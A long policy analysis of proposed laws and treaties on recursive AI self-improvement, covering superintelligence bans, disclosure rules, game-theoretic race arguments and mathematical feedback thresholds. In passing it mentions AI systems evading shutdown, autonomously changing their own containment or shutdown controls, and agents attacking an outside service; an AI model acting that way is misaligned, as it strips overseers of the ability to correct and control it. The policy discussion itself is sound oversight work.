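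Neither that announcement nor the sponsors' one-page summary defines recursive self-improvement. Casar's phrase "instead of humans" suggests that an assistant that helps an engineer would be legal, but an agent that replaces a research team would not. It doesn't make clear whether a company could legally use agents to replace half the team.

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale might have met that test. The announcement of 23 September requires a system to exceed human performance "across most domains". Both versions also include any system capable of disempowering humanity.

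This part of the bill regulates what a system can do, regardless of how a company built it. The superintelligence ban would cover a superintelligence designed entirely by people but not a closed loop that produced mediocre models, though that loop might violate the limits on precursors. It would also be hard to prove that a system could disempower humanity, since nobody could safely run the full test. The department would have to infer this from lesser abilities, such as hacking or evading shutdown.

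The penalties are far heavier than those in current AI laws such as California's SB 53, which has a maximum civil penalty of $1 million. People who recklessly violate certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reports that the prison term applies to certain company decision-makers and to individuals acting outside a company. The Standard reports that others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could lose intellectual property and other assets, or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution.

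After the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop covered models and approval to deploy them. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Westover and Sheffield's objection to judging models case by case would apply to the department's approvals. The pause would give time to work on that problem but wouldn't guarantee a solution.

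The length of the pause would depend heavily on the president. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause indefinitely by leaving posts empty, or quickly fill them with people who would write weak rules. President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence and not restrain it, so he would have little reason to prolong a pause.

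The bill has some support inside the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who spoke for himself and not the company. The article also described the bill as unlikely to pass the Congress of the time, which Republicans controlled.

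The November elections improved those odds, though probably not enough. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Even if all of them voted for a ban, it would need four other senators to overcome a filibuster, or eleven other senators and 40 other representatives to override a veto. Wiblin thinks an override would be hard at the current level of concern. Most legislative effort has gone into approaches other than a ban. As of 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on frontier AI, all of which would have a regulator evaluate models and let the government block dangerous ones.

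### Khanna's ban on self-improvement

Khanna represents part of Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. His planned Human Control Over AI Act addresses RSI more directly than the Sanders-Casar bill, but only a summary is public. Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, writes that Khanna gave the summary to CNBC and that her own outlet, The Next Web, had not seen the bill. Khanna does not appear to have introduced it since.

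According to the summary, the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve or autonomously change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. That agency would license training and deployment, and independent auditors inside every frontier developer would report directly to it.

The summary doesn't define recursive self-improvement, and Khanna has described it in different ways. In mid-September, the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026) quoted him as objecting to AI that can improve itself "and exceed human capability". Two weeks later, in a television interview covered by IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, he described it as AI that people no longer train and that "can train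 itself". He added that nobody can build this yet and that nobody should get to that point.

A system that meets the second description arguably already exists. A-Evolve-Training ran a model's post-training without human intervention, but it was nowhere near superhuman in general, so it would not meet the first description. Depending on the wording, Khanna's ban could apply to nothing that exists or could stop research already under way.

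The word "self" is another difficulty. A model that designs a successor leaves its own parameters unchanged, and the successor may have a different structure and training data. A developer could argue that neither model had improved itself, so the bill would need to cover successors explicitly.

The provisions on control are easier to apply, at least in part. Shutdown and containment systems are mostly ordinary software and hardware around the model, and changes to them can leave a record. A model's core objectives are much harder to inspect because they are not written down in one place. Training shapes them, and researchers can't yet reliably read them from the model's parameters.

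Because the ban applies to models that act on their own, a company might get around it by having an employee make the change. The summary addresses this with criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment. But those penalties would not cover an employee who approved an AI-designed training method without understanding it, because that employee would not have disabled any of these controls.

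### Two designs for an international ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Khanna consulted, has published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the Sanders-Casar threshold, and monitors smaller ones. The agreement would also restrict research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

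The research restriction covers work that a compute limit would miss. Under the Sanders-Casar pause, agents could keep looking for more efficient training methods in small experiments. MIRI's draft would forbid that search if it led towards superintelligence. Governments would have to decide which ideas are too dangerous to pursue, including ideas that a university researcher could test on a few chips. Such research is also much harder to detect than a large training run.

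*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, includes a ban on AIs improving AIs. The ban is meant for machine-learned systems, not ordinary software that people write by hand. Whether it applies depends on who or what does the research, whereas MIRI's restrictions depend on where the research leads. If a human mathematician found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing, MIRI's draft could prohibit the work, but ControlAI's ban would not apply. Both could prohibit the work if an AI system found the same method.

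For a government mainly worried about losing human control, ControlAI's rule fits the danger better. But it would affect much more of the work developers do today, including some routine programming.

### Whether a coding agent would break the law

Ben Lorica, a technology writer who considers the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low and is cautious about new regulation, thinks a ban would first need to define self-improvement. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether the definition would cover a company using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, the software that prepares data and trains a model. He asks the same about an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. Without a clear and enforceable answer, he isn't sure what a ban would prohibit.

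Lorica distinguishes a bounded improvement from one that improves the process used to generate further improvements. This distinction helps in theory, but his own example shows that it would be hard to apply. A training pipeline is part of the process that generates better models, so a literal reading could classify an agent that fixes one slow step in the pipeline as dangerous. The table applies three descriptions of the activity literally to four cases.

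| Case | Khanna: AI that "can train itself" | Casar: AI develops AI "instead of humans" | Lorica: AI improves the process of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent fixes a slow step in a training pipeline at an engineer's request | No | No | Arguably yes |
| An agent runs experiments and selects the best results | Unclear | Partly | Yes, if the results change how the company trains later models |
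| A-Evolve-Training runs four rounds of post-training | Probably | Probably, within limits that people set | Yes, because it changes the recipe |
| A commercial AI system trains a small language model for an ordinary user | No, because it trains a different model | Yes | No, unless it also finds a better way to train models |

In the last case, Conitzer asked a commercial AI system to train as large a language model as it could with the computing power available to it. The system did so from a single prompt, then tested various improvements when he asked for a better model. The resulting model was far less capable than the system that made it. A ban on AI developing AI without people would cover this harmless exercise unless the ban applied only above a minimum size or capability.

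The proposed prison sentences make the objection more serious. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. Requiring recklessness helps somewhat, because it protects people who had no reason to think they were taking a risk. But an engineer who uses coding agents every day would still need to know which tasks were legal.

Supporters of the Sanders-Casar bill can reasonably reply that a pause based on compute doesn't need a definition of recursive self-improvement. A company can calculate whether a run exceeds 10^25 operations and stop if it does, no matter who or what designed the run. This reply doesn't apply to the bill's limits on precursors or to Khanna's ban, because both depend on what AI does in research.

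For those provisions, supporters could accept a broad definition and let an agency exempt safe activities. The agency might approve coding assistants as a class and examine autonomous research agents one at a time. Mistakes in the definition would then cause delay more often than danger. Conitzer also notes that starting RSI may not be a sharp decision, but that people could make it one by defining a clear red line. Any such line would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but it would have to specify something an inspector can observe, such as an agent launching a training run above a stated size without a person's approval.

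Lorica prefers narrower rules. He finds it more practical, at least in principle, to require companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop a successor, though he asks who would set the criteria. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a model can do internal research. Public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a company's research tools and training systems.

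### Whether a ban would hand the lead to China

The most common political objection to a ban is that China would continue development. When lawmakers called for an emergency session on AI in September, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that the United States would "lose the race to China". Conitzer's paper offers a way to test this argument with a simple game.

Two players, which may be companies or countries, each decide whether to start RSI. Starting is worth 1 to the player that does it, but each process started does expected damage r to each player. If neither starts, both get 0. If one starts alone, it gets 1 − r and the other gets −r. If both start and the damage adds up, each gets 1 − 2r.

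In this version, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r whatever the other player does. Conitzer works through the cases where r is 1/4, 3/4 and 3/2, and the payoffs give the ranges around them:

| Expected damage | What each player should do | What this means for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| r below 1/2 | Start | Both players gain from RSI, so a ban makes both worse off |
| r between 1/2 and 1 | Start, although both would be better off if neither did | Prisoner's Dilemma: an agreement helps both, but each gains by breaking it |
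| r above 1 | Abstain, whatever the other does | Even a ban in one country makes sense |

Johnson's argument is correct if recursive self-improvement (RSI) is moderately dangerous. A country that banned RSI while its rival pursued it would suffer the damage from the rival's process and give up the benefit of its own. But if the danger is as great as many supporters of a ban believe, the United States should abstain even if China goes ahead, because adding an American process would do America more harm than good.

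Conitzer then changes one assumption and supposes that either every RSI process would end in disaster or none would, so a second process adds no risk. If both players start, each now gets 1 − r. With r at 3/2, a player gets −3/2 if it abstains when the other starts, and −1/2 if it joins in. If neither starts, both get 0. Each player should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

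Conitzer compares the decision to start recursive self-improvement (RSI) to one facing two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but a single candle could burn down the whole house, so neither would light one if the other didn't. Once one tenant has lit a candle, the other can't save the house by abstaining and may as well enjoy a candle too. Conitzer thinks this is closer than the Prisoner's Dilemma to the argument some people give for starting RSI, though he expects the truth to be somewhere between his two assumptions about damage.

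Johnson's warning about a race suggests a further loss that falls only on a country that abstains while its rival goes ahead. Suppose that this loss is 1 and that the damage adds up, with r at 3/2. If the rival starts, a country gets −2.5 by abstaining and −2 by joining in, so joining is better. If the rival abstains, the country gets −0.5 by starting and 0 by abstaining, so abstaining is better. Fear of falling behind can therefore undermine a ban in only one country, even when the risk is very high, but not a ban that both countries trust.

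In reply, Khanna proposes an enforceable treaty banning RSI, with monitoring of frontier developers. A working group of American and Chinese technologists would prepare it. He argues that China also wants to keep control of its models and, as a more closed society, has more to fear from losing that control. The two governments have at least agreed to begin a dialogue on AI risks.

This reply matters because Conitzer's game assigns both players the same damage, r. If the United States put the damage at 3/2 and China put it at 1/4, China would start regardless of what the United States did. Khanna's view of Chinese interests is plausible, but Chinese law does not yet reflect it, since the country's main rules on generative AI exempt internal research. Inspectors would also need to be able to detect cheating, or neither country would trust the other to abstain.

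Both American proposals would take effect in the United States first. The Sanders-Casar pause would start while diplomats were still seeking agreements, and both proposals would use export controls to slow rivals in the meantime. How much acting first would hurt the United States depends partly on how secure American models are. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing models from American companies. If so, China could continue from a stolen copy during an American pause. But the United States wouldn't gain much of a lead without a pause either, because China could steal the next model too.

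Conitzer suggests that the tenants may have reached their dangerous habit gradually. They had always lit tiny candles, which were safe, and they carried on lighting candles when only large ones were available. AI developers may likewise treat recursive self-improvement as the next step in a race they are used to running. Two governments that both wanted to stop would still have to agree on which research counts as starting recursive self-improvement. Otherwise, each could mistake the other's ordinary development for a breach.

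## Requiring disclosure first and setting the line later

Governments and companies have no shared definition of recursive self-improvement. They also have no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause, as the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, points out. The institute has started a research project on the problem with an initial grant of $875,000. Some policy researchers conclude that a government drawing the line today would probably put it in the wrong place. They want governments to first get developers to reveal more about their automated research and build agencies that can understand the answers, then decide on stricter duties.

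### Five tests for acting under uncertainty

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, assessed their case the following month in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). It found empirical support for the claim that full automation is getting closer, but much less evidence on how far automation would accelerate progress or how dangerous that would be. For example, Anthropic's own benchmarking pointed to a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent measurements up to August showed no recent speed-up.

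They still want the government to prepare, partly because they fear that a visible disaster would lead to hasty measures such as a broad ban on new data centres. They therefore look for "low-regret" policies, which would be worth having even if the worry proves exaggerated. Under their five tests, a policy should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible;
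3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries; and
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

The Sanders-Casar pause would fail the third test, because it would cause very large losses if automated research turned out to be harmless. A waiting period in the United States alone would cause much smaller losses, but it would still disadvantage the more cautious country.

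The institute makes 23 recommendations that it believes pass this test. Besides transparency and stronger agencies, they include better defences against cyber and biological attacks, tighter export controls, and technology for verifying future agreements. Clark (2026) notes in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*, that these measures would also give countries, especially the United States, more options later.

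### What developers would reveal

In September, senior researchers from competing companies joined academics in a broader call for disclosure. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The company researchers' participation doesn't bind their employers, but it makes it harder for those companies to dismiss the subject as outsiders' speculation.

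The paper focuses on an explosion driven by software alone. In this scenario, agents find better algorithms and data, and the company puts the improved agents straight back to work without waiting for new chips or factories. Using estimates from historical data, Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress could increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if returns to research held up and no other bottleneck appeared.

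Much of the evidence about those conditions is inside the companies. For example, researchers usually test an idea in small experiments before using it in a large training run. If the experiments have to grow in proportion to the training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. But if small experiments remain informative even as training runs grow, agents can keep using the company's existing chips to find improvements. Developers know how large their experiments have been and how well the results carried over, while outside economists mostly have to guess.

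The paper therefore asks policymakers to consider requiring standard reports to governments and independent auditors. The Institute for Progress wants much of the same information but would make only part of it compulsory.

| What developers would report | What it could show | Institute for Progress | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they divide resources between staff, experiments and research agents | Whether a bottleneck will limit the feedback | Voluntary publication | Possible legal duty |
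| How much research AI does, and how fast algorithms improve | Whether an acceleration has started | Voluntary publication | Possible legal duty |
| How people oversee research agents, and what goes wrong | Whether people are losing control | Legal duty | Possible legal duty |

Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) identify similar gaps in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, their October paper for the American research organisation RAND. They find that developers do not systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much computing AI-directed experiments use, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. The paper also introduces a taxonomy of activity relevant to RSI and proposes policy options meant to work across a range of possible trajectories.

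A regulator would need all three figures because they could differ widely. Suppose agents write 90% of a company's code and direct 40% of its experimental computing, but only 5% of its models' improvement comes from the agents' ideas. The code figure alone would make the research look almost fully automated, although people still had nearly all the useful ideas. At another company, agents might write less code but discover the training method responsible for most of its models' improvement.

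Sarma and colleagues add that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, but this finding doesn't cover systems that companies haven't disclosed. They also warn that research agents have insider access to a developer's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence future systems. This risk is a reason to ask about agents' access even at a company whose progress has not accelerated.

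### Whether the reports should be compulsory

The Institute for Progress thinks developers could go back to being more open. In 2020, for example, OpenAI published detailed information on the architecture, training and data of GPT-3. The institute argues that the leading companies probably already know most of the industry's general technical findings, so publishing them would give away little. It makes an exception for new breakthroughs and accepts that some information should go only to the government.

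But its own account shows how little companies now publish voluntarily. Voluntary publication also fits badly with its fourth test, because a company that reports how far it has automated its research gives rivals and critics information that non-reporting competitors keep private.

Anthropic's recent experience shows the value and limits of voluntary disclosure. The company gave METR extensive access for its November study, which attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's models to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. However, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. Confidential reports to a government would avoid much of this problem, so there is a good case for requiring companies to report at least the most sensitive figures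 this way.

According to the Institute for Progress, neither California's current law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether they involved internal use. It would also require confidential risk summaries, but these, like California's, could omit how much research the agents do.

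The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill introduced in June 2026, addresses the subject more directly. It would require reports on an internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The words "when unprompted" could exclude the ordinary case, in which an agent improves the next model because staff told it to. Congress could fix this by deleting those words.

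### An agency that can use the information

Reports are of little use to officials who can't interpret them. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for AI evaluation, at least $84 million a year. An earlier proposal from the institute included the same budget and a staff of 184. CAISI would also have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official.

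CAISI would place staff inside frontier developers, organise outside evaluators and sign contracts to support safety work, for example by paying for some of alignment teams' computing. Intelligence agencies would track automated research in China. These measures pass the institute's third test fairly easily, since the government would need the same expertise to deal with AI-assisted hacking or biological weapons.

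The institute calls $84 million a minimum and expects managing a real acceleration to cost substantially more. Combining roles could also create a conflict of interest. An agency that advises a company, funds its safety research and watches it for signs of danger may become reluctant to report that their joint work has failed. Congress could reduce this risk by separating the staff who award contracts from those who assess the company.

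### Planning now how to slow down later

The institute does not recommend slowing AI research yet. In a shorter version of its report, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say they aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh its disadvantages. If pacing became necessary, they would do it in two steps:

- **Define the thresholds.** The government would specify which automated research activities were likely to pose severe risks, and at what level.
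- **Move resources.** When a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing and talent away from the riskiest research.

Those resources could go to serving customers and developing new applications, or to research that made further automation safer. Suppose a company had 100,000 chips running agents that searched for better training methods. After crossing the threshold, it might leave 40,000 on that work, use 30,000 to serve customers and assign 30,000 to alignment and monitoring. The chips would keep earning money or producing research, so the company would lose less than in a pause. The institute believes that even if automated research were paced, AI could advance much faster than it does today.

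This plan is more specific about where the resources should go than about how to move them. Subsidies might work for a company that is short of money, but they would do little for one that expected its next model to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The boundary between safe and risky uses would be as hard to police as an exemption for safety work. Revenue from customers could also pay for more chips.

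The institute also doesn't set the thresholds. It wants CAISI to develop them with developers, chipmakers and outside evaluators, as part of guidelines that would also cover human oversight and safeguards. It does not ask anyone to commit to following the guidelines. It thinks their main benefit would come from the planning, because officials and companies would have worked through their options before they had to choose one quickly.

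Chan and colleagues also want measures prepared in advance and activated as evidence emerges. Their list includes stronger measures, such as limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period, pausing particular research workloads in data centres, or requiring some research agents to run on isolated networks. They warn that a badly designed power could let a government slow every company except one it favoured. Clear criteria, published before anyone knows which company will meet them first, would make that harder.

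### Regulating a company by what it spends

Any reporting duty needs a rule for who has to report. Chan and colleagues suggest concentrating the stronger duties on companies whose systems are best at AI research or pass a meaningful threshold of ability, but a regulator would have to measure that ability first. An older proposal, Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), avoids that measurement by basing the duties on a company's research spending. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

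They illustrate the advantage of a spending trigger with an example from automated research. A model above a legal compute threshold discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses the design to train a successor that falls below the threshold. Under a compute trigger, a regulator would have to decide whether the law covers the successor because a covered model designed it, and whether the answer changes if people contributed half the ideas or if the successor then designs a third model. Different states might decide differently. A spending trigger avoids these questions because the company remains covered whatever it trains.

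Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole. A drug that has left the factory usually doesn't become more dangerous because its manufacturer reorganises, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. AI developers look more like banks, because some risks come from how a company combines or protects its systems. For instance, a capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons could work with a weaker model that has it.

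If discovering a dangerous ability brought a company under stricter rules, the company would have a reason not to look for it. Similarly, a developer that faced heavy duties once agents did half its research might stop measuring their share. It would find it much harder to stop tracking its finances, because investors and tax authorities also want those figures.

However, spending is a poor guide to how strict the duties should be. A company that spends $2 billion on human scientists and one that spends $2 billion on running agents would have the same legal status. Automation could also reduce the cost of frontier research. If agents made each dollar 2.5 times as productive, a company could do $2 billion worth of research for $800 million and fall below the law's spending threshold. A large developer would more likely spend the savings on further research, but a new competitor might never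 reach the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what the duties should be. They think the main task of regulation, for now, is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. Their trigger suits that purpose because lawmakers can use it to identify who must report without first deciding how much automation is dangerous. A legislature could add a stricter tier for automation later, once the reports showed which measures were reliable.

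### Doubts about writing standards so early

Ball was more sceptical about rules for automated research in February 2026. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball (2026) thought automation might bring noticeably better models every month or two, or might lead to superintelligence within a few months to two years. He thought this uncertainty was the most important fact for policymakers.

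He therefore opposed imposing safety, security or testing standards at that time. He doubted officials could design them well, and thought a poor attempt would probably make developers' practices worse. He also expected better AI to change what standards could achieve and what people would want from them. This left trusting the developers as the best available option, but he wanted someone to check that they deserved it.

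Ball modeled his approach on financial auditing. If Walmart had to publish its income but nobody audited the figure, investors would have little reason to believe it. By his rough estimate, audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of their revenue on average. California's law requires developers to publish safety policies but has no equivalent check. Ball observed that when OpenAI released its first model after those provisions took effect, people were left to argue online about ambiguities in the company's policy.

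Financial auditors, though, check a company's accounts against common principles that a private body writes under public supervision. An AI auditor who checked only whether a developer had followed its own policy would have to approve a developer that followed a weak policy perfectly. Ball's proposal would expose broken promises, but somebody would still have to decide which promises were good enough. By November, he supported laws to keep AI development under practical human control, which goes beyond verifying what companies choose to promise.

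Salvaggio, writing for Tech Policy Press, questions the concept of recursive self-improvement, which any such standard would regulate, and asks what the "self" in it is. He argues that much of the recent progress comes from training models on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as code and mathematics, whereas the choice of a worthwhile research question can't be checked that way. A company's agents are also often copies of the same model, so they tend to converge on similar ideas. He compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, which produces noise.

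Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer in which agents tried to answer research questions taken from unpublished papers by human scientists. The agents handled the engineering but failed to recognise hopeless approaches and start again. This fits Anthropic's own account that Claude is weak at choosing goals. Newer agents may do better, and a company could still work much faster with people choosing the questions.

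His argument also suggests a useful question for developers. He quotes a technical paper's claim that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment." Regulators could use a reporting form to ask developers for that signal at each automated step. A company would name the test score or AI reviewer that had replaced a person's decision, explain how it knew the replacement was reliable, and state who could change it. Developers could answer without agreeing on what the "self" is. If what improves is really a company's whole arrangement of models, tests, chips and staff, that is also a reason to regulate the company rather than a single model.

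### Disclosure without an obligation to act

The main objection to starting with disclosure is that it commits nobody to do anything. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that no law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. It says that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, and that no external standard prevented this. The EU's Code of Practice is a partial exception, because its signatories commit to keeping risks acceptable.

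This autumn, for example, Anthropic warned in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, as Ball's November essay *Iron Makes Iron* recounts. METR published its study a few days later. Disclosure had worked about as well as its supporters could hope, producing a warning from the company and an outside assessment, yet no American regulator had a duty to respond. Public attention may have influenced Anthropic's later decisions to delay pretraining and test a waiting period, but another company could have published the same warning and carried on.

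Supporters can reply that a duty based on a bad measurement might do more harm than a delay. This reply is strongest while progress is steady enough for legislators to learn from the reports and then act, and it weakens if research accelerates. Even in the EU, where legislators had already written the rules, a year passed between the duties taking effect and the Commission gaining the power to impose fines. Chan and colleagues estimate that the pace of AI progress could increase several times over in a similar period after full automation.

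A legislature could combine the two by writing a deadline and a provisional threshold into the disclosure law. Developers would start reporting immediately, and an agency would have, say, 18 months to define a threshold for stricter duties. If the agency missed the deadline, the provisional threshold would take effect, perhaps requiring outside review before a company gave research agents more computing power or authority. The provisional threshold would be partly a guess. But developers that expected it to affect them would have a reason to supply data for a better one, and officials could not postpone the decision indefinitely by asking for another report.

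## Whether the feedback has a threshold that a law could name

An agency that has to define a threshold by a deadline could base it on mathematical models of AI progress rather than a guess. These models separate ordinary acceleration from self-sustaining feedback by how much further improvement each improvement brings. That measure doesn't include how intelligent the AI is, so a company could cross the threshold with fairly modest AI or stay below it with very capable AI.

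Suppose a company improves its AI by 10 points on some scale, beyond the progress it would have made anyway. The better AI helps with research, and each gain leads to another 0.7 times as large, so the next gains are 7, 4.9 and 3.4 points. The total approaches 10 / (1 − 0.7), or about 33 points. Feedback has more than tripled the original improvement, but the gains shrink toward zero. If each gain were 1.2 times the last, the gains would be 10 points, then 12, then 14.4. The tenth would be about 52 points, and the gains would keep growing for as long as the ratio stayed above 1.

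Epidemiologists use a similar number for infections. An outbreak grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average and dies out if each infects fewer than one.

### Deriving the reproduction number

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, derives such a ratio from an equation for the speed of progress. Without its time delay, the equation is:

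speed = r × f(x) × e^Φ(x)

The variable x is AI's capability at research, which Burtsev measures by how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become. The ‌baseline productivity of research, r, rises with staff, money and computing. The function f(x) describes how productive direct research remains as capability rises, and it falls as the easier discoveries run out. The function Φ(x) represents AI's contribution to its own development.

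One more unit of capability has two opposite effects on the speed, which three further symbols describe:

- **σ (frontier hardening):** the proportional fall in f(x), because the next discovery is harder.
- **a (recursive gain):** the proportional rise in research productivity if the company could use all of the AI's extra help.
- **χ (operational closure):** the fraction of that help, from 0 to 1, that gets through testing, review and training and improves the successor.

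Taking the logarithm of the equation turns the product into a sum. The slope of ln(speed) with respect to x is then χa − σ. Progress speeds up by itself when χa is larger than σ, or equivalently when the reproduction number R is above 1:

R = χa / σ

Suppose, for example, that each unit of capability makes further research 10% harder (σ = 0.10) and could raise productivity by 20% (a = 0.20). If 35% of that benefit reaches the successor, R is 0.35 × 0.20 / 0.10, or 0.7, and if 60% reaches it, R is 1.2. The same AI could therefore produce either of the sequences above, depending on how well the company uses the AI's work.

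The threshold does not depend on the baseline r, because r multiplies the speed at every level of capability. In this basic version, a company that doubles its research effort moves faster but gets no closer to the threshold.

Burtsev's full model includes a delay, τ, between an improvement and its effect on later research. The delay limits how quickly feedback can build but doesn't move the threshold. If R stays constant, an initial advantage can grow no faster than ln(R)/τ, however much research the company does. With a six-month delay and R at 1.2, the advantage takes at least 1.9 years to double. With R at 1.05, it takes more than seven years, so a company just past the threshold could look ordinary for a long time.

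Burtsev also simulated different feedback strengths, starting from 2026. His scale has an illustrative mark for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, and a higher one for superintelligence. The peak values of R below follow from his formula.

| Feedback | Peak R | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
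| Weak | About 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Moderate | About 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Strong | About 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | About 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Burtsev set the baseline using surveys of experts and chose the feedback parameters to show different patterns, since nobody has measured them directly, so the results are not forecasts. They still show that crossing a threshold at 1 would not mark a sudden change, because nothing in the equations jumps there. Weak feedback never comes near 1 but shortens the second interval by 19 years. Moderate feedback passes 1 only briefly, well before AGI, and leaves a lasting lead.

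### What economists estimate for today

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reaches a closely related condition in a different way. It defines self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs, such as staff and computing. Such acceleration doesn't require full automation.

Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. It multiplies three of them:

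1. how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort, after allowing for discoveries getting harder;
2. how much effective research effort rises with AI capability; and
3. how much AI capability rises with algorithmic efficiency.

Algorithmic efficiency here means how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If the product of the elasticities is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one. The first elasticity includes the growing difficulty of research, which Burtsev accounts for in σ.

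To estimate the product, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. They assume that 1% more research effort eventually brings 1% more efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. They estimate from Epoch AI's data that 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the ECI. A one-point gain would therefore lead to another full point only if it made research about 15% more productive, since 15 × 0.065 is about 1.

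Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies disagreed on whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, which works out to about 9% for each of the 16 points. Each point would therefore lead to roughly 0.6 of a further point. In the earlier illustration, an initial gain of 10 points would grow to about 25 in total.

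Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops seem to be strengthening but are "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true ratio even lower. But they have almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability. In a July 2026 research note for METR, two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

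Other figures in the same paper could reverse the result. One estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting improvements to every stage of training. If research effort still only tripled, the first elasticity would be ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1, and each point would bring about 1.2 further points. If AI had only doubled productivity, as some technical workers report, that figure would fall back to about 0.6. Defensible inputs can therefore put the industry either above or below the threshold.

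The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the first 12 of those 16 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, the average would still be 9%, but the recent effect would be about 19% per point, above the 15% threshold.

### What could hold the ratio down

Human approval affects χ. A company that gets 60% of its agents' useful work into the next model might manage only 35% once the agents propose more changes than reviewers can examine. In the worked example, this would lower R from 1.2 to 0.7. Burtsev stresses that χ does not measure autonomy. It can be high at a company where people must approve every change, if they review efficiently, and low in an autonomous system if most of its ideas fail.

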